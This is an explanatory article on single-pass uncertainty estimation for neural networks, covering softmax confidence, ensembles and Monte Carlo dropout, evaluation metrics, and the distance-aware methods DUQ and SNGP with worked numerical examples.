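# Single-pass uncertainty estimation in deep learning and its use in language models

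## What can one pass through a network say about its own uncertainty?

Single-pass uncertainty estimation is a group of machine learning methods that estimate the uncertainty of a neural network's prediction with roughly the computation needed to make the prediction. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training sets from examples. A forward pass is one run of an input through the network to an output. The usual methods run several passes, or several networks, and compare the results. Single-pass methods try to get similar information from one pass through one network or, when the network writes text, from the passes that produce one answer.

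In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) give a practical reason for estimating uncertainty. A model with 95% confidence in a wrong class gives false assurance, and people may not question it. If the model instead reports high uncertainty, a person can step in before anyone acts on the prediction.

### From input to probability

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its layers turn the input x, say the pixels of a photograph, into a hidden state z, the list of numbers by which the network represents the input at a given layer. The final layer holds one weight vector wᵢ for each class and multiplies it with z to give a raw score, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

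pᵢ = exp(wᵢ·z) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·z)

Softmax exponentiates the logits, which makes every score positive, then divides by their sum so that the scores add up to one. For example, a classifier for cats, dogs and birds might have the last hidden state z = (2, 1, 0) and the weight vectors (1, 1, 0) for cat, (0, 0.5, 0) for dog and (−0.5, 0.5, 0) for bird. The logits are 3, 0.5 and −0.5, their exponentials are 20.09, 1.65 and 0.61, and the probabilities are 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The simplest uncertainty scores use these probabilities directly. One is the largest probability, with a low value counting as uncertain. Another is the entropy, −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share.

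A text generator repeats the same steps for each token it produces. Its classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its softmax gives a probability to every token that could come next. A decoding rule picks one, and the network runs again on the extended text. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer as the result of applying a decoding rule to a sequence of next-token distributions, which depend on the prompt and the weights. An answer of twenty tokens takes twenty forward passes and yields twenty distributions. High entropy in one of them may mean only that two synonyms would serve equally well. Gillis and Trappenberg say the main obstacle to applying classification methods to language models is that token probabilities mix variation in wording with uncertainty about meaning.

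### Two reasons to be unsure

A person may be equally unsure whether a coin will land on heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) use these examples in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* to distinguish two sources of uncertainty. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, meaning it comes from the randomness or ambiguity of the outcome, and more data would not remove it. Uncertainty about the word is epistemic, meaning it comes from a lack of knowledge, and looking it up in a dictionary would remove it.

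The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap when the data have one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, so measuring another feature removes uncertainty that no number of further examples could reduce. Gillis and Trappenberg go further and treat the split as a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and epistemic under another.

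A softmax probability does not show which source of uncertainty it reflects. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote an example about a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may give 20% as a best estimate based on little data. The forecaster could also say how certain the estimate is, but a softmax layer outputs only the percentage.

If the hidden state in the cat example changes from (2, 1, 0) to (2, 1, 40), the logits stay the same because every weight vector has a zero in the third position. The probability of "cat" is still 0.90. If the training photographs all produced hidden states near (2, 1, 0), many similar examples support the first prediction, but none support the second. The effect does not require zeros in the weights. With K classes, the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, of which at most K − 1 are independent. A hidden state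 of 512 numbers feeding a ten-class softmax can therefore move in at least 503 independent directions without changing any probability.

Movement in the remaining directions can raise the network's confidence. Doubling the original hidden state doubles the logits to 6, 1 and −1, and the probability of "cat" rises to 0.992. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a version of this for inputs. A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions and applies a single linear map, plus a constant, in each. An input that moves outward along a straight line eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to the distance, and the largest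 softmax probability tends to 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in the outer regions. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence that divides all the logits by a constant, does not reveal these inputs. The problem comes from the architecture. Hein and colleagues also show that a classifier built on distances to training points drifts towards equal probabilities for all classes as the input moves away.

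The theorem does not directly cover images, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and pixel values are bounded. Softmax also does better on real images than the theory suggests. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, note that plain softmax confidence separates images like the training data from images of other datasets with an AUROC of 75% to 99%, where guessing gets 50%. Methods designed for the purpose typically add only 1 to 5 points. Pearce et al. argue that a deep network filters for the features that distinguish its classes. An image from another dataset has few of these features, or has them in odd combinations, which tends to produce a hidden state of smaller magnitude and so a flatter softmax. In their experiments, softmax confidence failed more because of overlap, where the network gives images from other datasets the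 same hidden states as training images, than because of extrapolation. Researchers call severe overlap feature collapse, and no score computed from the hidden state alone can correct for it.

### The usual remedies and their price

A more direct way to check whether a prediction has support is to see whether other networks that fit the training data equally well would make it too. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train M networks (five by default) on the same data from different random starting weights and average their predicted probabilities.

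The spread among the networks provides the extra information. Suppose five networks must decide between cat and dog, and each gives "cat" a probability of 0.60. The average is 0.60, and its entropy is 0.97 bits. If three networks instead give "cat" 0.98 and two give it 0.03, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but the individual networks have an average entropy of only 0.16 bits. The usual method treats the average of the individual entropies as aleatoric uncertainty and the rest of the 0.97 bits as epistemic uncertainty. The epistemic part is zero when the networks agree and 0.81 bits when they disagree.

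*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) estimates uncertainty from a single network using dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero. The method, called Monte Carlo dropout, leaves dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network T times, and measures uncertainty by how much the outputs vary. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for one set of plots and found that ten could give a reasonable estimate. In one experiment, they rotated an image of the digit 1 step by step. The network classified two of the intermediate images as a 5, sometimes with a high softmax output, but its outputs for those images varied widely over 100 passes.

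Many researchers read both remedies as approximations of one average, which appears in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) as

p(y = i | x, D) = ∫ softmax(f(x; θ), i) p(θ | D) dθ

Here D is the training data, θ is the weights, and p(θ | D) is how plausible those weights are given the data. Ensembles seem to cover more of the plausible weights than dropout does. Networks with different starting points settle into different solutions, while the variants that dropout creates stay close to one solution. Gillis and Trappenberg give this as the reason dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Early experiments fit this explanation. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. As M increased, the entropy of the predictions on letters rose much faster for the ensemble than for dropout,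 which still gave some letters a confident digit label.

The price is easy to count. The table assumes that an ensemble or a set of dropout runs averages its distributions at every token.

| Method | Networks to train | Passes per classified image | Passes per 20-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Single-pass method | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Deep ensemble of 5 | 5 | 5 | 100 |
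| Monte Carlo dropout, T = 10 | 1 | 10 | 200 |
| Ten sampled answers, compared | 1 | – | 200 |

Parallel hardware can avoid the extra time, as Gal and Ghahramani observe of dropout, but it doesn't reduce the total computation. The last row matters for language models because training even one more network may be infeasible. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on five language models, and the two that did best overall both sample several answers and measure how much they agree. Single-pass methods for text therefore compete with a strong alternative that needs roughly ten times as much computation.

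Single-pass methods fall into two main families. Distance-based methods, such as DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) and Mahalanobis scores, measure how far an input's hidden state lies from those of the training data. Evidential methods train the network to output a distribution over class probabilities, usually a Dirichlet, and take the spread of that distribution as epistemic uncertainty.

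Scores that measure distance from the training data have a geometric advantage over softmax confidence in detecting foreign inputs. Pearce and colleagues work out where an input's hidden state must fall to be flagged when the threshold is set so that 95% of the training data pass. Softmax confidence flags the input only if its hidden state is closer to a boundary between classes than 95% of the training states are, whereas a score based on the density of the training states flags it if its hidden state falls anywhere outside the training clusters.

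### How researchers grade an uncertainty score

No dataset includes the true uncertainty of each input, so researchers test whether an uncertainty score is useful for some task. Suppose a network trained on handwritten digits receives five inputs, and a method gives each one an uncertainty score.

| Input | Score | Unfamiliar? | Ambiguous? | Wrong label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a clear 3 | 0.10 | no | no | no |
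| B: an ordinary 4, labelled 9 | 0.35 | no | no | yes |
| C: a digit between 1 and 7, labelled 1 | 0.60 | no | yes | no |
| D: a 7 on a photographed house, labelled 7 | 0.50 | yes | no | no |
| E: a picture of a shirt, labelled 8 | 0.80 | yes | no | yes |

**Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection** means identifying inputs that come from a different source than the training data, here D and E. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Five of the six pairs of an OOD and a familiar input are in the right order, because E scores above A, B and C, while D scores above A and B but below C. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, compared with an expected 0.5 for random scores. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake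 as the alarm threshold is lowered. Flagging E raises the first share to 1/2, flagging C raises the second to 1/3, and flagging D raises the first to 1, so the area is 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

Accuracy does not predict this number. Pearce and colleagues trained small networks on three digit classes, with the final weight vectors either frozen in various arrangements or trained freely. Every arrangement reached about 99.5% accuracy, but only networks with evenly spread or freely trained vectors were good at detecting pictures of clothing.

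The AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, replaces the false-alarm rate with precision, the share of flagged inputs that are OOD. In the example, precision is 1 when the threshold catches E and 2/3 when it catches D. The AUPR is the average of the two, 0.83, which matches the AUROC only by coincidence. If the test had ten copies of each familiar input, the AUROC would stay at 0.83, but ten copies of C would rank ahead of D, so precision at D would drop to 2/12 and the AUPR to 0.58. AUPR values from tests with different proportions of OOD inputs are therefore not comparable.

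Both measures depend only on the order of the scores. **Calibration** concerns their size. A calibrated network is right about 90% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions. If a network makes 100 predictions at 0.9 and gets 75 right, and 100 at 0.6 and gets 60 right, the gaps are 0.15 and 0, and the ECE is 0.075. The ECE depends on the choice of bins. A network can also be calibrated but useless for telling right predictions from wrong ones, if it gives every input the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Many papers therefore add the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true outcome, or the negative log-likelihood, minus the logarithm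 of the probability given to the true class. Both reward probabilities that are close to 0 or 1 as well as calibrated. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that good calibration on familiar data only weakly predicts a network's behaviour once the data change.

**Selective prediction** lets the system answer only when the score is low enough and otherwise abstain or hand the case to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, risk is the error rate among those answers, and the risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. In the example, answering only A gives a risk of 0 at 20% coverage. Adding B, D, C and E in order of their scores gives risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. With a good score, risk would rise steadily with coverage, but here it jumps early because of the confident mistake on B.

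### Unfamiliar, uncertain, wrong

Being unfamiliar, being ambiguous and being misclassified are different properties of an input, as the five inputs show. D is unfamiliar, but the network labels it correctly. C comes from the familiar source and the network labels it correctly, but the image is ambiguous. B is familiar and unambiguous, but the network gets it wrong. The same five scores have an AUROC of 0.83 for detecting unfamiliar inputs, 0.75 for the ambiguous one and 0.67 for the errors, so an AUROC means little unless one knows which of the three properties the labels record.

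Mistakes like B happen in real networks. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two test pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that an ImageNet classifier gets wrong. It calls one a typewriter keyboard with 83% confidence and the other a stone wall with 88%. Both pictures come from the same source as the network's training data.

High entropy, unfamiliar input and error can also occur separately in text generation. A request for a story has many good continuations, so Ou and colleagues class the variation in the answers as aleatoric, and high entropy does not indicate a mistake. A question about events after the end of training is unfamiliar, but the model may answer it falsely with full confidence. The model can also give a false answer to an ordinary question on a common subject, and a detector of unfamiliar prompts would miss that error.

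## Why do networks lose track of distance from their training data?

Softmax confidence does not account for how far an input is from the training data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* that this is a flaw even for someone who wants only good probabilities and doesn't otherwise need to detect unfamiliar inputs. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) give a longer version of the argument in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*. Both papers introduce SNGP.

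### The case for an even guess

Suppose some test inputs come from the same domain as the training data and the rest come from elsewhere. However many training examples there are, they show how labels relate to inputs only inside that domain.

To compare predictions, Liu and colleagues use a strictly proper scoring rule, a penalty that is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. The Brier score and the log-likelihood are strictly proper, but the expected calibration error is not, since a classifier that ignores its input can still be perfectly calibrated.

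Nobody can minimize the average penalty over all inputs, since the labels outside the domain are unknown. Liu and colleagues minimize the worst case instead:

min over p of [ max over p* of S(p, p*) ]

Here p is the classifier's prediction, S is the expected penalty, and p* ranges over every possible truth that agrees with the training data inside the domain. Outside it, p* can be anything. The problem is a game in which an opponent sees the prediction and then picks the most damaging truth. It has a unique solution, where K is the number of classes:

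p(y | x) = p_in(y | x) · P(x inside) + (1/K) · P(x outside)

The classifier should weight its learned prediction by the probability that the input belongs to the training domain, and give the remaining weight to an even guess across the classes. In the earlier cat, dog and bird example, the learned prediction was 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. If the input lies outside the domain, the opponent makes the true label "bird", and this prediction gets a Brier score of 1.76. An even guess scores 0.67 whatever the label. Any other prediction puts some class below 1/3, and scores worse than 0.67 when the opponent picks that class. If the input has an 80% chance of lying inside the domain, the best probability for "cat" is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.79.

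The only optimal solution depends on P(x inside), the probability that an input belongs to the domain, so a classifier must estimate that probability, explicitly or implicitly, to reach the optimum. Liu and colleagues conclude that the classifier needs a good notion of distance from the training data. This conclusion is less rigorous than the theorem, because a classifier could also estimate the probability in another way, for example by training on samples of outside inputs.

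The most questionable assumption is that there is an opponent. Consider the 7 on a photographed house from the earlier example, which a network trained on handwritten digits labels correctly. Suppose the network gives "7" a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine digits. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.01 if it is right and 1.79 if it is wrong, while an even guess always scores 0.90. On average, the network's answer beats an even guess if it gets more than half of such inputs right. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the point in a footnote. They assume that the outside world is adversarial and that all classes differ in meaning, as when a cancer model confuses two cancers that need entirely different treatments. These assumptions do not fit a pickup truck shown to a classifier with a "truck" class, where leaning towards "truck" is sensible.

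The theorem also assumes a sharp border between the inside and outside of the domain. It takes P(x inside) and the predictions inside the domain as given, without a way to compute them. Liu and colleagues present it as a reason to care about the domain probability, not as an algorithm.

### Distance awareness

Liu and colleagues call a classifier distance aware if some uncertainty score u computed from its prediction, such as the entropy or the variance, satisfies

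u(x) = v(d(x, X_in)), with d(x, X_in) = the average of d(x, x′) over training inputs x′

where v is a monotonic function and d(x, x′) is a suitable distance between inputs. For sentences, a suitable distance would reflect difference in meaning rather than the number of words changed.

Average distance from the training data is a crude measure of how far a point is from them. Suppose the data form two tight clusters on a line, at −10 and +10. A point at 0, in the empty gap, has an average distance of 10, the same as a point inside either cluster. The 2020 paper averages squared distances, which gives 100 at 0 and 200 inside a cluster, so a point in the gap counts as closer to the data than a training point does. Both papers cite a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model over functions whose variance grows away from the data, as the classic model with this property. With the usual kernel, its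 variance is low only near individual training points and would be high in the gap, so it matches the intended notion of distance better than the papers' formula does.

With a dense layer, the usual final layer of a classifier, any two classes satisfy

log(p_cat / p_dog) = (w_cat − w_dog) · z = ‖w_cat − w_dog‖ × (distance of z from the cat–dog boundary)

with the distance counted as negative on the dog side. For z = (2, 1, 0) in the earlier example, the weight difference is (1, 0.5, 0), which has length 1.12. The hidden state lies 2.24 from the boundary, and the product, 2.5, corresponds to odds of about 12 to 1 for "cat". Confidence rises as z moves away from the boundary, whether or not any training example ever landed there.

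Liu and colleagues still recommend distance from the decision boundary for finding ambiguous examples when all inputs come from the same source as the training data. They prefer distance from the training data when inputs may come from somewhere else and the worst case matters.

### Feature collapse in the two moons

The two papers illustrate the problem with a toy dataset called two moons, which has two crescents of 500 points each in the plane, separated by a curved boundary. A third cluster, away from both crescents, represents unfamiliar inputs and is not used in training. The network has 12 residual layers with 128 units each. A residual layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it.

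All the methods classify the crescents almost perfectly, but their uncertainty differs. A Gaussian process applied directly to the two coordinates is confident near the crescents and uncertain everywhere else. An ensemble of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout are both uncertain near the boundary but confident about the unfamiliar cluster. Networks that share the same kind of output layer can all be overconfident in the same empty region, so comparing them doesn't reveal the overconfidence.

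Replacing the dense layer with a Gaussian process that measures distance between hidden states was not enough in the two-moons test. The uncertainty still largely followed the boundary, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the earlier layers. To separate the crescents, the network only has to encode which side of the boundary a point is on, so it can discard the point's position along the boundary. A point far from the training data can then receive the same hidden state as an ordinary training point, a problem called feature collapse that no output layer can undo.

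The usual training loss encourages networks to lose track of distance from their training data. Liu and colleagues explain that the loss keeps falling as the logit of the correct class grows, so training stretches the hidden space along the few directions that separate the classes. The network becomes very sensitive to changes in those directions and comparatively insensitive to changes in all others.

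Fixing only the hidden layers is not enough either. Spectral normalization, which constrains the weights, spread the hidden states out better, but a dense output layer remained confident far from the data. Only spectral normalization combined with a Gaussian process output layer produced uncertainty like that of the plain Gaussian process.

The evidence is coloured maps of a plane, where straight-line distance is an obvious choice. The main maps in the 2020 paper also favour the Gaussian process models somewhat, because they show the variance for those models but a score based on the predicted probability for the ensemble and dropout. When Liu and colleagues plotted that score for every method, the boundary influenced the maps more.

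### A limit on shrinking and stretching

To rule out collapse, Liu and colleagues require the hidden layers h to satisfy a bi-Lipschitz condition. For every pair of inputs,

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′), with 0 < L₁ < L₂

The lower limit, L₁, keeps different inputs from sharing a hidden state. The upper limit, L₂, keeps trivial changes, such as slight pixel noise, from moving the hidden state far. If L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is 2, two inputs that are 10 apart have hidden states between 5 and 20 apart.

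A network can meet this condition and still change the order of distances. With the same constants, an input at distance 3 from a training point may land at distance 1.5 from it in the hidden space, while an input at distance 1 lands at distance 2. The order is guaranteed only if one distance is more than L₂/L₁ times the other, which is four times in this example.

A network that compresses its input cannot meet the condition exactly. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and a linear map to a hidden state of 512 numbers sends at least 2,560 independent directions to zero. Perfect preservation would also be undesirable, because a network that copies its input preserves every distance but has learned nothing about the classes. Liu and colleagues therefore aim for approximate preservation.

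Constraints on weights concern distances between the raw numbers that enter the network, but people care about distances in meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes its words but reverses its meaning. Liu and colleagues show that a limit on the raw distance still implies a limit on the distance in meaning, with looser constants. For example, if a change in meaning is 20 times as large as the raw change, the lower constant for meaning falls to L₁/20. Data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its examples, can do better near the training data, because a person chooses which alterations should leave the hidden state unchanged.

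### Penalizing the gradient

One way to impose the condition is to add a penalty to the training loss, as DUQ does. The gradient of an output f with respect to the input x measures how fast f changes as x moves. A two-sided gradient penalty adds a term such as

λ · (‖∇ₓ f(x)‖ − 1)²

where λ sets its strength. A one-sided version would punish only gradients longer than 1, which limits stretching but permits collapse. The two-sided version also punishes gradients that are too short.

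The penalty constrains f only at the inputs used in training. Even there, if f outputs a single number, a gradient of length 1 means that f responds to movement in one direction, but it may still ignore movement in every perpendicular direction.

Liu and colleagues object to the penalty for a different reason. In a residual network, where each block computes x + g(x), a penalty that holds the block's gradient at 1 can push the correction g towards zero, so that the block merely copies its input. In their experiments, the penalty could also make training deep residual networks unstable, and it seemed to restrict the network too much on harder tasks.

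### Normalizing the weights

SNGP uses the residual structure instead. Suppose the correction g in a block has Lipschitz constant α, meaning that it never makes the distance between two inputs more than α times as large. Let two inputs be a distance D apart. Their corrections differ by at most αD, so adding the corrections can bring the inputs closer by at most αD or push them apart by at most αD. The distance after the block lies between (1 − α)D and (1 + α)D. After B blocks, the constants are

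L₁ = (1 − α)^B and L₂ = (1 + α)^B

as long as α is below 1 and the input and hidden state have the same number of dimensions.

Spectral normalization controls α by limiting the Lipschitz constant of g. In the simplest block, g multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant and applies a function that never increases distances, such as ReLU. The Lipschitz constant of g is then at most the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. Spectral normalization keeps this value below a chosen bound c.

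Computing singular values exactly at every training step would be slow, so the method estimates the largest one by power iteration. It starts from a random vector u of length 1 and repeats

v ← Wᵀu / ‖Wᵀu‖, then u ← Wv / ‖Wv‖

Each round turns the vectors further towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate is λ̂ = uᵀWv, and if it exceeds c, the method replaces W with (c/λ̂)W. For example, if W multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, its largest singular value is 3. If u starts out pointing equally along both coordinates, the estimate is 2.86 after one round and 3.00 after two. With c = 0.5, rescaling after one round reduces the largest singular value to 0.52, slightly above the bound, because power iteration approaches the true value from below. Liu and colleagues found one round per training step sufficient. Implementations usually keep u from the previous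 step, so the estimate improves as training proceeds.

### How much the bound guarantees

The two-moons network has 12 residual layers. For two inputs that enter these layers a distance of 1 apart, the formulas give the following limits.

| Bound α on each block | Smallest possible distance after 12 blocks | Largest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.00024 | 130 |
| 0.95 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3,000 |
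| 1 | 0 | 4,096 |
| 6 | 0 | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ |

A bound of 0.1 gives a meaningful guarantee but lets each block change its input only slightly. At 0.5, the ratio L₂/L₁ is about 530,000, so the network is certain to preserve the order of two distances only if one is more than 530,000 times the other. At 0.95, the lower limit is so small that two hidden states that close would be barely distinguishable in ordinary computer arithmetic. These are worst cases, since two inputs reach the lower limit only if all 12 blocks pull them together as strongly as the bound allows.

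When α is 1 or more, there is no positive lower limit on the distance between outputs. For example, a block with α = 1 can compute g(x) = −x, so x + g(x) collapses every input to zero.

The image experiments in both papers fall in this range. Liu and colleagues suggest bounds between 0.95 and 1 for dense layers, but they set c = 6 for the Wide ResNet, an image classifier built from convolutional layers, because tighter bounds made its predictions worse. They think that the normalization controls the singular values of convolutional layers imprecisely, and that dropout and batch normalization, which rescales hidden values during training, may change them further. They advise trying several bounds and keeping the smallest that preserves accuracy. For BERT, a language model that they fine-tuned to classify text, they used c = 0.95 on one dense layer and left the transformer layers unchanged,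 because they believed that BERT already preserved distance after its earlier training on large amounts of text.

A bound below 1 is sufficient but not necessary to prevent collapse, so a network with c = 6 may still keep distinct inputs apart, though the theorem does not guarantee it. Liu and colleagues ask whether the normalization is precise enough for convolutional layers or whether some other mechanism preserves the distances.

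## How do DUQ and SNGP turn distance into uncertainty?

Once the hidden layers keep different inputs apart, the output layer must turn the distance between hidden states into a measure of uncertainty. DUQ compares the hidden state with one centre per class. SNGP computes a variance for each logit that is small near the training data and large elsewhere, and uses it to lower the classifier's confidence.

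### DUQ: one centre per class

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) introduced DUQ in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*. It has no softmax layer. Each class c has a weight matrix W_c, which maps the hidden state z to a list of n numbers, and a centroid e_c, which is a running average of those lists over the training examples of the class. A radial basis function (RBF) kernel, a bell-shaped function of distance, gives the class its score:

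K_c(x) = exp(−‖W_c z − e_c‖² / (2nℓ²))

The score is 1 at the centroid and falls towards 0 with distance, faster if the length scale ℓ is small. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score and takes the distance to that class's centroid as the uncertainty. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) writes this as

u(x) = 1 − max_c K_c(x)

*probly* (2026), which describes a software library of uncertainty methods, uses ℓ = 0.1 and centroids of 512 numbers. Suppose an input's projections differ in every coordinate by 0.1 from the cat centroid, 0.2 from the dog centroid and 0.3 from the bird centroid. With these settings, the scores are 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01, and the uncertainty is 0.39. An input that differs from every centroid by 0.5 in every coordinate has scores of about 0.000004 and an uncertainty of almost exactly 1.

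The scores do not have to add up to one, and this is what preserves the information about distance. If DUQ divided the scores by their sum, an input with scores of 0.0004 and 0.0001 would come out as 80% cat and 20% dog, although it is far from both. DUQ therefore trains each class as a separate yes-or-no question, an approach called one-versus-rest, and adds up the losses:

L = −Σ_c [y_c log K_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − K_c)]

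Here y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the first example input is a cat, the three terms are 0.50, 0.15 and 0.01. The cat term is the squared distance to the cat centroid divided by 2nℓ², so training pulls the hidden state towards that centroid. The other two terms push it away from the other centroids.

For fixed weights, the centroid that minimizes the pull term is the average of the class's projected hidden states. Each training step uses only a minibatch, a small group of examples, so DUQ keeps a moving average:

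N_c ← γN_c + (1 − γ)n_c

m_c ← γm_c + (1 − γ) Σᵢ W_c zᵢ

e_c ← m_c / N_c

The minibatch has n_c examples of class c, and the sum runs over them. With γ = 0.999, the value in *probly*, a single minibatch accounts for about a thousandth of the centroid. A training step then looks like this:

1. Run the minibatch through the network and compute K_c for every class.
2. Compute the loss L, and add the two-sided gradient penalty, applied to the sum of the scores, to prevent feature collapse.
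3. Update the network's weights and the matrices W_c by gradient descent.
4. Update the centroids with the moving average.

Prediction takes one forward pass, one projection per class and a comparison of the scores.

DUQ's single uncertainty score does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. An ambiguous image that differs by 0.2 from both the cat and dog centroids has an uncertainty of 0.86, and so does an unfamiliar image that differs by 0.2 from the cat centroid and is far from all others.

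DUQ is also difficult to train. The loss pushes the centroids further apart with every minibatch and they do not settle by themselves, so Van Amersfoort and colleagues also penalize large weights. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ failed to reach a reasonable quality with a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet and on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. It attributes the failure to the gradient penalty, and reports that training improved after replacing the penalty with spectral normalization and carefully choosing the length scale, momentum and learning rate. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) also removes the gradient penalty, and replaces the hidden layers with a network that satisfies the bi-Lipschitz condition by construction.

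The penalty may not be the only cause. Liu and colleagues found the kernel layer hard to optimize with many classes and replaced it with SNGP's output layer in their 2022 comparison. The matrices W_c are also large. If both z and the centroid have 512 numbers, each matrix has 262,144 weights, for a total of 2.6 million with ten classes and 262 million with a thousand. A dense layer for a thousand classes needs about half a million weights.

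### SNGP: a Gaussian process on the hidden states

SNGP keeps the logits but treats them as uncertain. A Gaussian process assumes that the logits of any group of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. Before training, every logit has mean zero, and the covariance between the logits of inputs i and j depends on the distance between their hidden states:

k(hᵢ, hⱼ) = σ² exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2)

The kernel amplitude σ sets how large the logits can be. The logits of two hidden states have a correlation of 0.61 when the states are a distance of 1 apart, and 0.01 when they are 3 apart. Knowing the logit at one hidden state therefore helps a lot in predicting the logits at nearby states, but hardly at all for distant ones.

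Training data reduce the variance around them. The formula is exact when the labels are numbers with Gaussian noise. With a noise variance of 1, it is

var(x) = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ(K + I)⁻¹k*

where K contains the covariances among the training inputs and k* those between x and each training input. Suppose that σ is 1 and nine training examples share one hidden state. At a distance d from it, the variance is 1 − 0.9 exp(−d²), which is 0.10 at the training examples, 0.67 at a distance of 1 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. The predicted logit meanwhile returns to zero, so a far-away input ends up with an even guess, as the worst-case argument recommends.

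This is impractical for a deep classifier because inverting K takes time proportional to the cube of the number of training examples, which is on the order of 10¹⁴ operations for 50,000 images. Combining the classification loss with a Gaussian prior also does not give a closed formula. SNGP approximates the kernel with random features to avoid inverting the large matrix, and uses the Laplace approximation to get a formula for the variance.

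### Random Fourier features

The output layer first turns the hidden state h into a list of D features:

φ(h) = √(2σ²/D) · cos(Rh + b)

The algorithm draws the entries of the matrix R from a standard Gaussian and those of b from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2π, then keeps them fixed. The logit is a weighted sum of the features, g = φ(h)ᵀβ, and β contains the only weights this layer learns.

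The inner product φ(h)ᵀφ(h′) approximates the kernel. For a row r of R and its shift b, the product of two cosines satisfies

2 cos(r·h + b) cos(r·h′ + b) = cos(r·(h − h′)) + cos(r·(h + h′) + 2b)

The second term averages to zero because b is equally likely to be any angle. In the first term, r·(h − h′) is a Gaussian variable with variance ‖h − h′‖². Its average cosine is exp(−‖h − h′‖²/2), which is the kernel. Averaging over D rows approximates this value. With 1,024 features and σ = 1, the typical error is 0.02 to 0.03.

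That error showed up in a one-dimensional regression test by Liu and colleagues. The random-feature version had low variance near the data and high variance elsewhere, like an exact Gaussian process, but the cosines added a ripple. The error also makes the predicted logit only roughly zero far from the data. However, the logit stays bounded no matter how far the hidden state moves, because a cosine never exceeds 1, whereas the logits of a dense layer grow without limit.

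### The posterior over the last layer

The output layer is an ordinary linear classifier on these features. Its weights have a prior, β ~ N(0, I), which is the distribution assumed for them before seeing any data. Gradient descent trains β together with the hidden layers on the usual cross-entropy loss plus the penalty ½‖β‖², which comes from the prior, and produces a best estimate, β̂.

The Laplace approximation then estimates how precisely the data determine β. It replaces the true distribution over β given the data, the posterior, with a Gaussian centred on β̂ whose width depends on the curvature of the loss there. If the loss curves sharply, a small change in the weights would fit the data much worse, so the data pin the weights down. For two classes, the inverse of the covariance matrix, called the precision, is

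Σ̂⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

where the sum runs over the training examples, φᵢ is the feature vector of example i and p̂ᵢ is its predicted probability. Each example adds precision in the direction of its own features. For a new input, the variance of the logit is

var(x) = φ(x)ᵀ Σ̂ φ(x)

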